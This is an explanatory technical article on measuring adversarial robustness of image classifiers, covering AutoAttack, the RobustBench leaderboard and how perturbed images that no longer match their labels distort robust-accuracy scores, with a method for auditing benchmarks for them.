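# How invalid images distort measured robust accuracy, and how to audit a benchmark for them

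## How robust accuracy is measured

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list. Its robust accuracy is the share of test images for which it returns the dataset's label under every small change the test allows. Researchers use robust accuracy to compare defences against adversarial perturbations, which are changes to an image, often too slight for a person to notice, that make a classifier return a different label.

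The score counts every such change of answer as the classifier's error. That is fair only if the altered image still matches its label, and sometimes it doesn't. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) examined the 2,629 test images that their own classifier, the strongest at the time, misclassified under attack. They judged 727 of these images invalid, meaning roughly that the label no longer fitted the image.

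### The images and the budget

Those images came from CIFAR-10, the dataset used in most of this research. Krizhevsky, in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, describes 60,000 colour images in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Developers train on 50,000 of them and test on the other 10,000, which include 1,000 from each class. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in total. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports a best clean accuracy of 99.5%, where clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a classifier labels correctly.

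A perturbation adds a small positive or negative amount to each of the 3,072 numbers. The perturbation budget, written ε, caps its size. In the most common version, l-infinity, ε is the largest change allowed to any single pixel value, and the usual setting for CIFAR-10 is 8/255. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so each can move up or down by at most eight steps, about 3% of the range. An attack can change all 3,072 values at once and choose the direction of each separately, so it has far more room to draw a pattern than one might expect from an eight-step limit.

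Classifiers trained in the ordinary way collapse under this. A standard network on the public leaderboard that RobustBench maintains has 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.0% robust accuracy. The defence that has held up best is adversarial training, in which developers attack the training images and then train on the results. Bartoldson and colleagues write it as a minimisation wrapped around a maximisation:

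$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le 8/255} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\right]$$

Here x is an image, y its label, δ the perturbation, f the classifier with adjustable weights θ, and L a loss that grows as the classifier does worse. The inner part searches for the perturbation within the budget that raises the loss most, and the outer part adjusts the weights to lower that loss. Solving the inner part exactly is infeasible, so Bartoldson and colleagues approximate it with ten attack steps per training image, which makes a training iteration take about nine times as much computation as a normal one.

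### A worst case that nobody can compute

For a test set of n images, robust accuracy is

$$\mathrm{RA}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathbf{1}\Big[\arg\max_c f_c(x_i+\delta) = y_i\Big]$$

The classifier gives every class c a score and predicts the class with the highest one. The bracket equals 1 if that prediction matches the label and 0 if it doesn't. Because of the minimum, an image scores 0 if any perturbation within the budget makes the classifier get it wrong. The budget includes δ = 0, which leaves the image unchanged, so an image that the classifier gets wrong when clean also scores 0. Robust accuracy therefore can't exceed clean accuracy.

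Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues note in *RobustBench*, the paper behind the leaderboard, that computing the minimum exactly is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, so the running time of every known exact method grows explosively with the size of the problem. Evaluators therefore run an attack, which is a search for a perturbation that makes the classifier mislabel the image. If the search succeeds, the image's term in the sum is 0. If it fails, the evaluator records a 1, although a better search might still succeed. The measured figure is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy, and a weak attack can overstate how robust a defence is.

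Certification methods give a lower bound on robust accuracy by proving that no perturbation within the budget can change the network's answer. For networks not trained with certification in mind, the proofs usually cover far fewer images than are actually robust. For one small network on the leaderboard, a proof covers 32.24% of the test images and the attack fails on 32.64%, so its robust accuracy is known to within half a percentage point. However, its clean accuracy is only 44.73%. For the top-ranked networks, the table gives only the upper bound, and how close that is to the true robust accuracy depends on the quality of the attack.

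### The four attacks in AutoAttack

The standard test is AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, put together because authors kept testing their defences with badly tuned ones. The usual choice had been projected gradient descent, or PGD. It computes which direction of change in each pixel value would raise the loss, takes a step that way, pulls back any value that has left the budget, and repeats:

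$$x^{(k+1)} = \mathrm{Proj}_{\varepsilon}\Big(x^{(k)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L\big(f(x^{(k)}), y\big)\Big)$$

Croce and Hein trace its failures to the fixed step size α and to the usual loss, cross-entropy. Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier assigns to the label. When the classifier is extremely confident, the gradient of this loss rounds to zero, so the attack has no direction in which to change the image. Multiplying all the classifier's scores by a large constant produces this effect without changing its predictions.

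AutoAttack's first component, APGD-CE, keeps the cross-entropy loss but adjusts the step size automatically. It starts with a step of 2ε and runs for 100 iterations. At set checkpoints, it halves the step if fewer than three quarters of the recent updates raised the loss or if the highest loss found has stopped rising. After halving the step, it resumes from the point with the highest loss.

The second component uses the same search with a different loss, the targeted difference of logits ratio (DLR):

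$$\frac{s_t - s_y}{s_{(1)} - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(s_{(3)} + s_{(4)}\big)}$$

Each s is one of the classifier's scores, y is the label, t is the wrong class the attack targets, and the subscripts (1), (3) and (4) mark the highest, third-highest and fourth-highest scores. Multiplying every score by the same constant doesn't change the fraction, so inflated confidence no longer makes the gradient vanish. On one CIFAR-10 network, accuracy fell from 81.30% on clean images to 79.67% under APGD-CE and 41.16% under this attack. The attack runs once for each of nine target classes, which covers every wrong class on CIFAR-10.

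The third attack, FAB, also tries nine target classes, but it searches for the smallest perturbation that causes a misclassification, whereas the first two accept any within the budget. The fourth, Square, uses no gradients. It tries random changes to the image, for up to 5,000 queries, and keeps those that move the classifier's scores towards a wrong class. This makes it useful against defences that make gradients unreliable without making the classifier more robust.

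Croce and Hein fixed all these settings in advance, so nobody tunes the test to a particular defence. They ran it on 49 published models with no random component. Robust accuracy was lower than originally reported for all but one model, and more than ten percentage points lower for 13. Using a variety of attacks matters most for unusual models. Against one network, FAB had no effect, APGD-CE reduced robust accuracy to 39.99% and Square to 20.44%, and the four attacks together reduced it to 18.50%. On conventional adversarially trained networks, FAB and Square may add nothing. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), a study of low-compute adversarial training that uses AutoAttack on the full CIFAR-10 test set at 8/255, reports that FAB and Square broke no image that the two APGD attacks had missed.

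### What AutoAttack counts, and what it saves

An image counts as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds on it. The attacks run in the order given above, each only on the images that the classifier still gets right. A sample run in the project's documentation, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *robustbench*, uses 50 images and two attacks. The classifier gets 46 of the clean images right, an initial accuracy of 92%. APGD-CE breaks 19 of those 46, and a second attack breaks one of the remaining 27, so the final score is 26 out of 50, or 52%. The four images that the classifier got wrong at the start are never attacked, but they still count as errors in that score.

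Anyone inspecting AutoAttack's saved images needs to know that some may be unperturbed. The code starts with a copy of the clean test set and overwrites an image only when an attack succeeds on it. Images that the classifier misclassified before any attack therefore stay unperturbed, as do images that survived all four attacks. Every other image is saved in the version made by the first attack that succeeded.

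For the leading CIFAR-10 model, with 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy, this gives the following breakdown of a standard run's output:

| Images | Number | Version in the output | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong when clean | 632 | Original | Failure |
| Right when clean, broken by an attack | 1,997 | Perturbed | Failure |
| Survived all four attacks | 7,371 | Original | Success |

Nearly a quarter of the 2,629 failures occur without any perturbation. The attack would have altered only about 2,000 of the 10,000 "adversarial images" saved from such a run.

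APGD-CE normally produces most of the altered images because it runs first. For one well-known network in Croce and Hein's results, it accounts for roughly 2,800 of 3,000 broken images. This probably affects how the images look. Its first step of 2ε, pulled back to the budget, puts almost every pixel value at the edge of its permitted range, and the search continues from there. FAB would often have found a smaller change, but it isn't run on images that APGD-CE has already broken, so the saved perturbation is not necessarily the smallest one that works.

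### RobustBench and its current standings

AutoAttack is the test; RobustBench is where the results go. It combines a public leaderboard with a downloadable collection of models, and its stated aim is to track "the real progress in adversarial robustness". Bunzel counted 186 robust models across its four tracks for bounded perturbations in 2026:

| Dataset | Type of limit | Budget | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
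| CIFAR-10 | l-infinity | 8/255 | 98 |
| CIFAR-10 | l2 | 0.5 | 20 |
| CIFAR-100 | l-infinity | 8/255 | 38 |
| ImageNet | l-infinity | 4/255 | 30 |

CIFAR-100 has the same format as CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, and ImageNet contains larger photographs. The l2 limit applies to the square root of the summed squared changes, so if one pixel value changes a lot, the others can change less.

Separate tracks cover common corruptions such as fog. Their score is accuracy on the corrupted images, averaged over corruption types and severity levels. Because no attacker searches for the worst case, this score measures something different from robust accuracy, although both are reported as robustness.

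Croce and colleagues restrict which models may enter so that the attack stays meaningful. An eligible classifier must have gradients that are generally non-zero, always give the same output for the same input, and classify without running an optimisation loop. Defences that break these rules mostly make the attack's search harder without making the classifier more robust.

Even so, AutoAttack sometimes misses perturbations that an attack designed for a particular defence would find. The leaderboard therefore has a "Best known robust accuracy" column, which gives the lowest figure from any accepted evaluation. Another column marks AutoAttack's result as potentially unreliable when Square lowers the score by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks have finished. Square doesn't use gradients and should not beat attacks that do, so when it does, the gradients are suspect. The network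 that AutoAttack left at 18.50% prompted this rule. Running Square with thirty restarts instead of one lowered that network's robust accuracy to 7.40%.

On 2 April 2026 the top of the CIFAR-10 l-infinity table, with the ordinary network from the bottom for comparison, read:

| Rank | Network | Clean | AutoAttack | Best known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
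| 2 | MeanSparse WideResNet-94-16 | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| 3 | WideResNet-82-8 | 93.11% | 71.59% | 71.59% |
| 4 | RaWideResNet-70-16 | 93.27% | 71.07% | 71.07% |
| 5 | WideResNet-70-16 | 93.25% | 70.69% | 70.69% |
| 99 | WideResNet-28-10, ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Bartoldson and colleagues trained the first and third networks. The second is their higher-ranked network with an extra operation, MeanSparse, inserted after training. It would rank first under AutoAttack alone, but its score fell by more than two points under a version of APGD that replaces MeanSparse with a smooth substitute when computing gradients. The unreliability flag was not triggered because it depends only on the Square attack.

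RobustBench ranks models by their best known robust accuracy, while Bunzel ranks the same table by its AutoAttack column and so names MeanSparse the most robust model. By the best known robust accuracy, first and second place are 0.61 percentage points apart, or 61 test images. The field has also slowed, with the newest of the 98 models in Bunzel's count dating from 2024.

### The assumptions behind the score

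Going from "73.71%" to "this classifier fails on 26.29% of images" takes several assumptions, and AutoAttack tests hardly any of them.

One assumption behind robust accuracy is that each clean image is labeled correctly. If the dataset labels a cat as a dog, a classifier that answers "cat" is marked wrong before any attack begins, and AutoAttack leaves the image unperturbed.

Robust accuracy also assumes that every allowed perturbation preserves the label. Croce and colleagues define the set of perturbations as "typically" chosen so that the true label stays the same, and they take their budgets from earlier literature on the understanding that it "should". Nobody checks this expectation for each image. The code only compares the classifier's answer with a stored number and has no access to what the picture shows. The expectation is also demanding, because the formula takes a minimum over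 the whole budget. The label must stay correct under every allowed combination of 3,072 small changes, including those an attack selects because they changed a well-trained classifier's answer.

The perturbed files must also stay within the budget. AutoAttack makes this easy to check by printing the largest perturbation at the end of a run (0.03137, or 8/255, in the sample run). However, this value covers only the images in memory, not files that someone later converts or resizes. The budget also varies slightly across the leaderboard, where a handful of entries use 0.031 (about 7.9/255).

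Every mismatch between answer and label is the classifier's mistake only if all of these conditions hold. The upper-bound argument also depends on them, because a successful attack proves a failure only when the right answer for the attacked picture is known. If the perturbation has turned the picture into something else, the formula still gives a 0, but the classifier may have answered correctly, and the measured figure is no longer an upper bound on how often it gets attacked images right.

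## What counts as an invalid image

Nobody can say whether a perturbed picture still matches its label without first saying where the right answer comes from. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, assume a labelling oracle, a function that returns the true label of any possible image:

$$\mathcal{O}:\ \mathbb{R}^d \to \{1,\dots,C\}\cup\{\bot\}$$

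For CIFAR-10, d is 3,072 and C is 10. The symbol ⊥ means that an image fits no class. The oracle is an ideal that researchers approximate by asking people. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015) describes an early attempt, in which 349 people said whether each sample was a digit and, if so, which one. In *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024), 364 people either named the class in a generated image or said that the image was outside the task.

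The answer that careful viewers would give is the image's oracle label. When a benchmark scores an image x′ against a label y, the image is invalid if

$$\mathcal{O}(x') \neq y$$

Images that fit no class are also invalid, since ⊥ never equals y. The condition doesn't depend on the classifier's answer, so a classifier's mistake doesn't make an image invalid.

Software-testing researchers use "valid" more loosely. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, call an image valid if a person can confidently give it any label from the task's list, and they check separately whether that label is the original one. They ran five programs that generate test images from pictures of the digit 5. On photographs of house numbers, 90% of the images from one program, Sinvad, were valid in this sense, but only 9% of those valid images still showed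 a 5. The other 91% are invalid under the oracle condition, because a benchmark would score them against the wrong digit.

A classifier receives only pixel values, so it seems fairer to score it on what those values show than on which photograph they came from. If an altered image always kept the label of the original photograph, no perturbation could make it invalid, and a classifier would be at fault for answering "dog" to an altered photograph of a horse in which every person also saw a dog. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, do score against the original label, counting an answer as a mistake if it differs from the label that people gave the clean image. They assume that their perturbations are too small to change the true class, but concede that the true class of an altered image is hard to define,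 since the image probably no longer matches any real scene.

No simple formula can replace the viewers. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance measure aligned with the oracle if, for any image x, every image of the same class is closer to x than any image of a different class. With such a measure, one labelled example per class would be enough to classify every image correctly by picking the nearest example. Finding the measure is therefore as hard as solving the classification task. The l-infinity distance is not aligned, and staying within the budget does not prove that an image has kept its label.

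### Kinds of invalid image

Bartoldson and colleagues divide invalid images into deceptive and ambiguous ones. A deceptive image clearly seems to show a class other than y, so its oracle label is that other class. In their examples, the perturbations had added features of birds, deer or dogs. Viewers can't clearly make out any class in an ambiguous image, so its oracle label is ⊥. A benchmark could still give credit for the right answer on a deceptive image, but not on an ambiguous one, because it has no right answer.

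"Deceptive" and "ambiguous" describe what a viewer sees. An auditor also needs to know how the mismatch arose, and it may have nothing to do with the attack. With a label error, the stored label was wrong before anyone perturbed the image. Tramèr and colleagues rule this out by assuming that y = O(x) for every image in the dataset, which is not a safe assumption in an audit. A label error can even make the benchmark reward a wrong answer and penalize a correct one. Suppose the dataset labels a cat as a dog and the classifier also answers "dog". It passes the clean test, and if the attack then changes its answer to "cat", the benchmark records a failure.

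Faults in the image file are the most mundane cause of invalid images. If images and labels end up in different orders, each picture gets another picture's label. If an attack doesn't clip its output, pixel values can fall below 0 or rise above 255, and display software may alter them before a person sees the image. Elsayed and colleagues avoided this by first rescaling pixel values to the range 40 to 215, which left room for the perturbation. Resizing blends neighbouring pixels, so it changes both the picture and the perturbation. Rounding can push a perturbation over its budget. If the budget is 0.031, an 8-bit file rounds the largest changes up to 8/255, or about 0.0314.

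An image that slightly exceeds the perturbation budget usually still shows its class, so it may pass the oracle condition. An auditor should exclude such images anyway, but count them separately from images whose content has changed.

### When the oracle label changes and when the answer changes

Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, sort perturbed images without reference to any classifier. Let S(x) be the set of all images within the budget around a clean image x. They split it in two:

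$$OI(x)=\{x'\in S(x):\mathcal{O}(x')=\mathcal{O}(x)\}\qquad OS(x)=\{x'\in S(x):\mathcal{O}(x')\neq\mathcal{O}(x)\}$$

OI(x) is the oracle-invariant set and OS(x) is the oracle-sensitive set. Membership in either set depends on how the perturbed image compares with the clean one, whereas validity depends on how it compares with the stored label. If the stored label is correct and ⊥ counts as a change, OS(x) contains exactly the invalid images. But if a cat is labelled as a dog, every perturbation that leaves the cat recognisable is oracle-invariant, yet the perturbed image is invalid.

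Addepalli and colleagues argue that a classifier should ideally keep its prediction throughout the oracle-invariant set and switch to the new label in the oracle-sensitive set. They set no requirement for images without an oracle label. They also assume that a perturbation budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 is too small to change any oracle label, but the 727 invalid images cast doubt on this.

Two older terms are defined by the classifier's answer as well as the picture. A sensitivity adversarial example is the familiar kind, where the classifier's answer changes even though the picture's class doesn't. In an invariance adversarial example, the picture's class changes but the classifier's answer stays the same. The table starts from a clean image that the dataset and the classifier both label correctly.

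| | Classifier's answer stays the same | Classifier's answer changes |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle label stays the same | Correct answer, scored as a success | Sensitivity adversarial example, scored as a failure |
| Oracle label changes | Invariance adversarial example, scored as a success | Invalid image scored as a failure, although the new answer may be right |

The bottom right cell has no standard name, and the formal definitions make it easy to overlook. Tramèr and colleagues define a sensitivity adversarial example only by a changed answer and a perturbation within the budget. They state the assumption that the oracle label is unchanged, but the definition doesn't require it. Every image in the right-hand column therefore meets the definition, including those where the classifier correctly responded to a change in the picture.

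*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) introduced the invariance adversarial example and allowed perturbations of any size. Tramèr and colleagues limit the perturbation size because otherwise any ordinary 3 that a classifier mistakes for an 8 would be an invariance adversarial example for every 8 in the dataset. They also require the new oracle label to be a real class, so their definition excludes an unrecognisable smear that the classifier still gives the original label.

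AutoAttack saves only the perturbations that succeed, so inspecting its output will not reveal invariance adversarial examples, however many exist within the budget.

### Visible changes and hard images

The validity of a perturbed image depends only on whether its content survives, however obvious the perturbation is. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) separate indistinguishable perturbations, which no person could detect, from content-preserving ones, which can be as conspicuous as the attacker likes. Their example of the second kind is an illegal stream of a boxing match. The pirate can crop the picture or film a television screen to get past the copyright filter, and the audience still sees the fight.

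Much of the criticism of the 8/255 budget concerns visibility instead. Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2022), in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, argue that the budget is "unrealistically strong" because simple software can detect the resulting images. They attacked an undefended network trained on CIFAR-10, computed each image's Fourier spectrum (how much of each fine or coarse pattern it contains), and trained a standard classifier to separate clean images from attacked ones. A random forest working from the images alone detected every AutoAttack image in their test. It missed 53% of the images from DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest change that will fool the network.

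Lorenz and colleagues infer that AutoAttack seems to alter images "beyond reasonable class boundaries". Their experiment can't support that, since they collected no human labels and trained the detector only to tell attacked files from clean ones. A detector could do this almost perfectly even if the correct labels had not changed. Whether an attack changes what people see also depends on the network used to make it. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (*Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, 2023) found that perturbations made with ordinary, undefended networks hardly changed what people reported seeing in larger photographs.

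Riccio and Tonella's data show that automated checks and people can disagree widely about which images are valid. DAIV, one of the programs they tested, rejects images that look unlike its training data. It rejected 59 of 99 altered handwritten digits that both human assessors had accepted, probably because the alterations left the black background not quite black. It also accepted four images built from ordinary photographic textures in which people could find no real object.

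People can spot these perturbations as well. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, showed 330 participants photographs of birds at 224 by 224 pixels. Each participant judged ten birds, each in a clean version and in versions perturbed at 1, 2, 4 and 8/255. They recognised over 80% of the 8/255 images as perturbed and missed nearly all of those at 1/255. However, the participants had seen sample perturbed images beforehand, and they only had to say whether someone had altered the image, not name the bird. An image they correctly marked as perturbed may still have shown a clearly recognisable bird.

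The two measures can even give opposite results. An altered image can have a different oracle label from its original only if viewers can see a difference between the two. But a viewer who sees only the altered image has nothing to compare it with. A convincing deceptive image would look like an ordinary photograph of a dog, so a participant in a detection study would probably mark it as clean.

People also confuse difficulty with invalidity. When Elsayed and colleagues showed people images for about 63 milliseconds, followed by distracting patterns, perturbations with ε = 32 on the 0–255 scale caused more mistakes. With unlimited time, people generally still saw the original class, so the images were hard but valid. Bartoldson and colleagues likewise found that people were often right even when they had low confidence in their answers. If careful viewers choose the stored label, even slowly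 or with little confidence, the image has kept enough of its class that misclassifying it is the classifier's error.

### Difficult cases

People disagree, so an oracle made of people needs a rule for turning many answers into one. Let p_c(x′) be the share of viewers who name class c. A simple rule is

$$\mathcal{O}_\tau(x')=\begin{cases}c & \text{if } p_c(x')\ge\tau\\ \bot & \text{if no class reaches } \tau\end{cases}$$

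The threshold τ must be above one half, so that two classes can't both reach it. Tramèr and colleagues recruited 40 evaluators and set τ at 70%. Almost any threshold would work for clean handwritten digits, because the evaluators were unanimous on 98 out of 100, and more than 90% of them agreed on each of the other two. The choice matters more for perturbed images, on which evaluators agree less.

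Addepalli and colleagues show a frog that looks partly like a deer after an attack at 16/255, twice the usual budget. With a 70% threshold, the rule returns "frog" if 80% of viewers say "frog", so the image is valid and a classifier that answers "deer" is wrong. If only 60% say "frog", the rule returns ⊥ and the image is invalid, even though "frog" is still the most common answer. An auditor has to decide whether the stored label only has to fit the image better than any other label, or whether no other label can come close. Addepalli and colleagues avoid this choice in training by teaching the classifier to match a blend of its predictions on the clean image and on a more heavily perturbed version.

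An image may split viewers evenly between two classes. Gaziv and colleagues tried to make such images by perturbing photographs towards two classes at once, and partly succeeded. Bartoldson and colleagues show a horse that, after a weaker attack of the kind used in training, could be a horse, a dog or a cross between the two. Any threshold above one half gives an evenly split image the value ⊥, the same as a blur in which nobody sees anything, even if every viewer is certain of their answer. To distinguish the two, the auditor has to record viewers' confidence as well as the class they name.

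The number of viewers also changes what a threshold means. With three viewers, two votes make 67%, so a 70% rule requires all three to agree. An audit also needs a rule for images without a consensus. Tramèr and colleagues required 70% agreement when they counted how often an attack had changed the label, but used the most popular answer when they scored classifiers on the resulting images. Riccio and Tonella showed each image to two people and discarded it if only one called it valid. For house numbers, that removed between 24% and 32% of each program's images, the ones most likely to be borderline. As they describe the count, two people who read different digits in an image would still be recorded as agreeing that it was valid.

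Some altered images are recognisable only beside the clean original. A viewer who knows that the picture began as a frog may find the frog easily. The classifier is not given the original, so the fair comparison is with viewers who see the altered image alone and have not seen the original earlier. Showing viewers both images tests whether the altered image still shows the same thing, which is closer to Gilmer and colleagues' content preservation. An image can pass that test and still have no oracle label when viewed alone.

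A definition of an invalid image also needs to specify who views the image and for how long. Riccio and Tonella's definition calls for people who know the domain. Few people could name 200 species of bird, so an ordinary viewer's failure to do so would be little evidence that an image is invalid. CIFAR-10 requires less expertise, but viewers must still know its labeling rules. Bartoldson and colleagues told their raters that "truck" means only big trucks and that pickup trucks belong to neither the truck nor the automobile class. Many of Elsayed and colleagues' images would be invalid if viewers had only 63 milliseconds, but most of those would be valid if viewers had no time limit. Longer viewing may not always make an image valid, however. When Gaziv and colleagues used perturbations from adversarially trained networks, the effect on people was much the same at any viewing time from 100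 to 800 milliseconds.

The last case is an image that was already unclear before the attack. Elsayed and colleagues chose a photograph of a cat that looked somewhat like a dog. A perturbation of only 8 steps on the 0–255 scale made it look more like a dog, even to someone who studied it at length. If viewers no longer call it a cat, the image is invalid under the oracle condition, whatever the reason. How much the attack contributed depends on what the same viewers would have called the clean version, so an auditor must collect labels for both, as Bartoldson and colleagues did.

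## Whether a small perturbation can change what an image shows

A cat that already resembles a dog is an easy target for an attack. The standard budget, which lets each pixel value change by up to 8/255, is based on the assumption that no such change can move any correctly labelled test image out of its class. Experiments on people mostly support this assumption for attacks on ordinary networks, but attacks on robustly trained networks, the kind ranked in robustness benchmarks, are different.

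### Why the budget looked safe

At 8/255, a perturbation made with an ordinary network looks like faint noise, if a viewer notices it at all. Addepalli and colleagues assumed that perturbations of this size leave labels unchanged. In their CIFAR-10 examples, attacked images at 8/255 look much like the clean ones, some at 16/255 look partly altered, and many at 32/255 show another class. For SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, they consider perturbations imperceptible only up to 4/255. They support these limits with example images rather than a count of what viewers saw.

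People also tolerate a good deal of random noise. Gaziv and colleagues estimate that people can still recognise objects in 224 by 224 pixel photographs after random perturbations with an l2 norm of up to 30, with pixel values between 0 and 1. That is a typical change of about 20/255 to each of the image's 150,528 values, more than twice the standard budget. But adversarial perturbations aren't random, so this estimate is weak evidence about the worst case.

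### Distances between images of different classes

A more formal way to justify the budget is to compare it with the distances between classes. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) searched four datasets for the images with different labels that were closest in l-infinity distance. They first set aside a handful of duplicated or very noisy training images in SVHN and in Restricted ImageNet, a subset of ImageNet with broader classes.

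| Dataset | Budget ε | Closest pair within the training set | Closest pair of a test and a training image | Last distance divided by ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 7 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 3.5 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 45 |

Turning a CIFAR-10 test image into the nearest training image of another class would require changing at least one pixel value by 56 steps out of 255, but the perturbation budget allows only eight.

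Yang and colleagues also proved that such gaps leave room for a perfectly robust classifier. Suppose that images of different classes always lie at least 2r apart. For each class i, let the classifier compute

$$f_i(x)=\frac{1}{r}\,\mathrm{dist}\big(x,\mathcal{X}^{(i)}\big)$$

where the distance runs to the nearest image of class i, and let it predict the class with the smallest value. For a clean image of class y, f_y is 0 and every other value is at least 2. A perturbation of size r changes each distance by at most r, and so changes each value by at most 1. The value for y can rise no higher than 1 and the others can fall no lower than 1, so y remains the smallest, barring an exact tie. With the CIFAR-10 distances, r is 0.106, more than three times the budget.

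The proof guarantees that the classifier is robust, meaning that it returns the stored label y everywhere within r, but it doesn't show that y still fits the perturbed image. Yang and colleagues note that they measured only the images in the datasets, and that images of different classes might lie closer together in the full distribution. They expect such images to be too rare to appear in a test set. That is reasonable for photographs, but an attack isn't limited to images that someone could have photographed.

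What matters for validity is the smallest perturbation that gives an image a different class. Tramèr and colleagues write it as

$$\varepsilon^*(x)=\min\big\{\|\Delta\| : \mathcal{O}(x+\Delta)\notin\{y,\bot\}\big\}$$

ε\*(x) is a minimum over every possible image, and the image that attains it is typically not in the dataset. If the dataset contains an image x′ of another class, ε\*(x) is at most the distance from x to x′. The distances in the table are therefore upper bounds on ε\*. Showing that a budget is safe requires a lower bound, which no search through a dataset can supply.

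The dataset distances can overstate the margin. The closest two CIFAR-10 training images with different labels are 0.212 apart, so their pixel-by-pixel average is 0.106, or about 27/255, from each of them. The average can't have both labels, so a change of about 27/255 is enough to make at least one of the two originals invalid. A smaller change might also be enough, because averaging mostly alters backgrounds and other details that have no bearing on the class.

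Two images can also be far apart in l-infinity distance and still show the same thing. The distance is only the largest difference in any pixel value, so two photographs of the same dog, taken a moment apart, could easily differ by more than 56 steps at the edge of an ear.

### Handwritten digits that people read differently

Tramèr and colleagues looked for the missing images on MNIST, a dataset of 28 by 28 greyscale images of handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1. They chose MNIST because it was the only dataset on which networks had become robust to large perturbations, and because comparing two digits pixel by pixel makes some sense. They used perturbation budgets of 0.3 and 0.4.

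The construction uses no classifier. It starts from a test digit and gathers training images of a different digit, which depends on the test digit (a 1 is always matched with a 7 or a 4). It then makes many versions of each image by rotating it up to 20 degrees, shifting it up to six pixels, shearing it up to 20% and resizing it up to 50%. A slightly rotated 7 is still a 7, so these versions keep their labels, but one of them may line up with the test digit much better than any image in the dataset. The program picks the closest version and changes the value of every pixel in the test digit towards that version as far as the budget allows.

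They made 100 images this way at each budget. One of the researchers also altered 50 test digits by hand, using an image editor that enforced the limit. Their 40 evaluators labelled a mix of clean and altered digits, and an alteration counted as successful if at least 70% agreed on a new label.

| Images | Share that people gave a new label |
|---|---|
| Clean digits | 0% |
| ε = 0.3, automated | 21% |
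| ε = 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| ε = 0.4, automated | 37% |
| ε = 0.4, by hand | 88% |

People switched labels at a perturbation of 0.3, although every test digit is at least 0.812 from the nearest training image of another class. This does not follow from the averaging argument alone, because 0.3 is less than half that distance.

The switching rates probably understate how many digits can become invalid. The rule requires agreement on a new label, so it excludes altered digits that people couldn't read or agree on. A label-changing perturbation may also exist even when an attempt to find one fails. At 0.4, the program succeeded on 37% of its digits and a person with an editor succeeded on 88%, so the program missed many of these perturbations.

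The pixel values may explain the jump between the two budgets for hand-made images. Blank paper is 0 and full ink is 1. With a budget of 0.4, an editor can draw a new stroke at 0.4 and fade an old one to 0.6, so the two are nearly equal in strength. With a budget of 0.3, the new stroke reaches only 0.3 and the old one fades only to 0.7, so the original digit still dominates.

*Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the study, describes a simple classifier that would miss such a change. It rounds every pixel to black or white at a threshold of 0.5 before classifying the digit. Rounding removes most perturbations, so the classifier is very robust by the usual measure. But it also erases a stroke added at 0.4 and restores one faded to 0.6 to full strength, so the classifier keeps predicting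 the original digit even when people see a different one.

The classes in MNIST are well separated, yet a permitted perturbation can change what some of its images show. This doesn't establish that the same is true of colour photographs at the standard budget of 8/255, because the MNIST budget of 0.3 is about 77/255, almost ten times as large, and digits on a blank background are unusually easy to redraw. For photographs, Tramèr and colleagues cite other researchers' results at intermediate sizes. Perturbations of 32/255 can blend one CIFAR-10 class into another, and those of 25/255 reliably fooled people who labelled CIFAR-10 images. On ImageNet, a pattern of 16/255 can make a cat look like the print on a shower curtain, which is also an ImageNet class. All of these perturbations are at least twice the standard budget.

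### Why a better distance is hard to find

A distance that fully matched human labels could replace l-infinity and allow a budget under which every image is valid. But such a distance would already solve the classification task, since the nearest labelled example would always give the right answer. Tramèr and colleagues also prove the converse. Given a perfect classifier f, the distance between two images can be defined as 0 if f gives them the same label and 1 if it doesn't, and this distance matches human labels exactly.

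The proof concerns only a perfect match, so a distance can still be good enough for most images. With an imperfect distance, however, some image x will have a picture of another class at distance ε\*(x) and a picture of its own class further away. The same-class picture is a fair test of the classifier, but a budget below ε\*(x) excludes it. A larger budget may include it, but will also include the picture of the other class, which is not a fair test.

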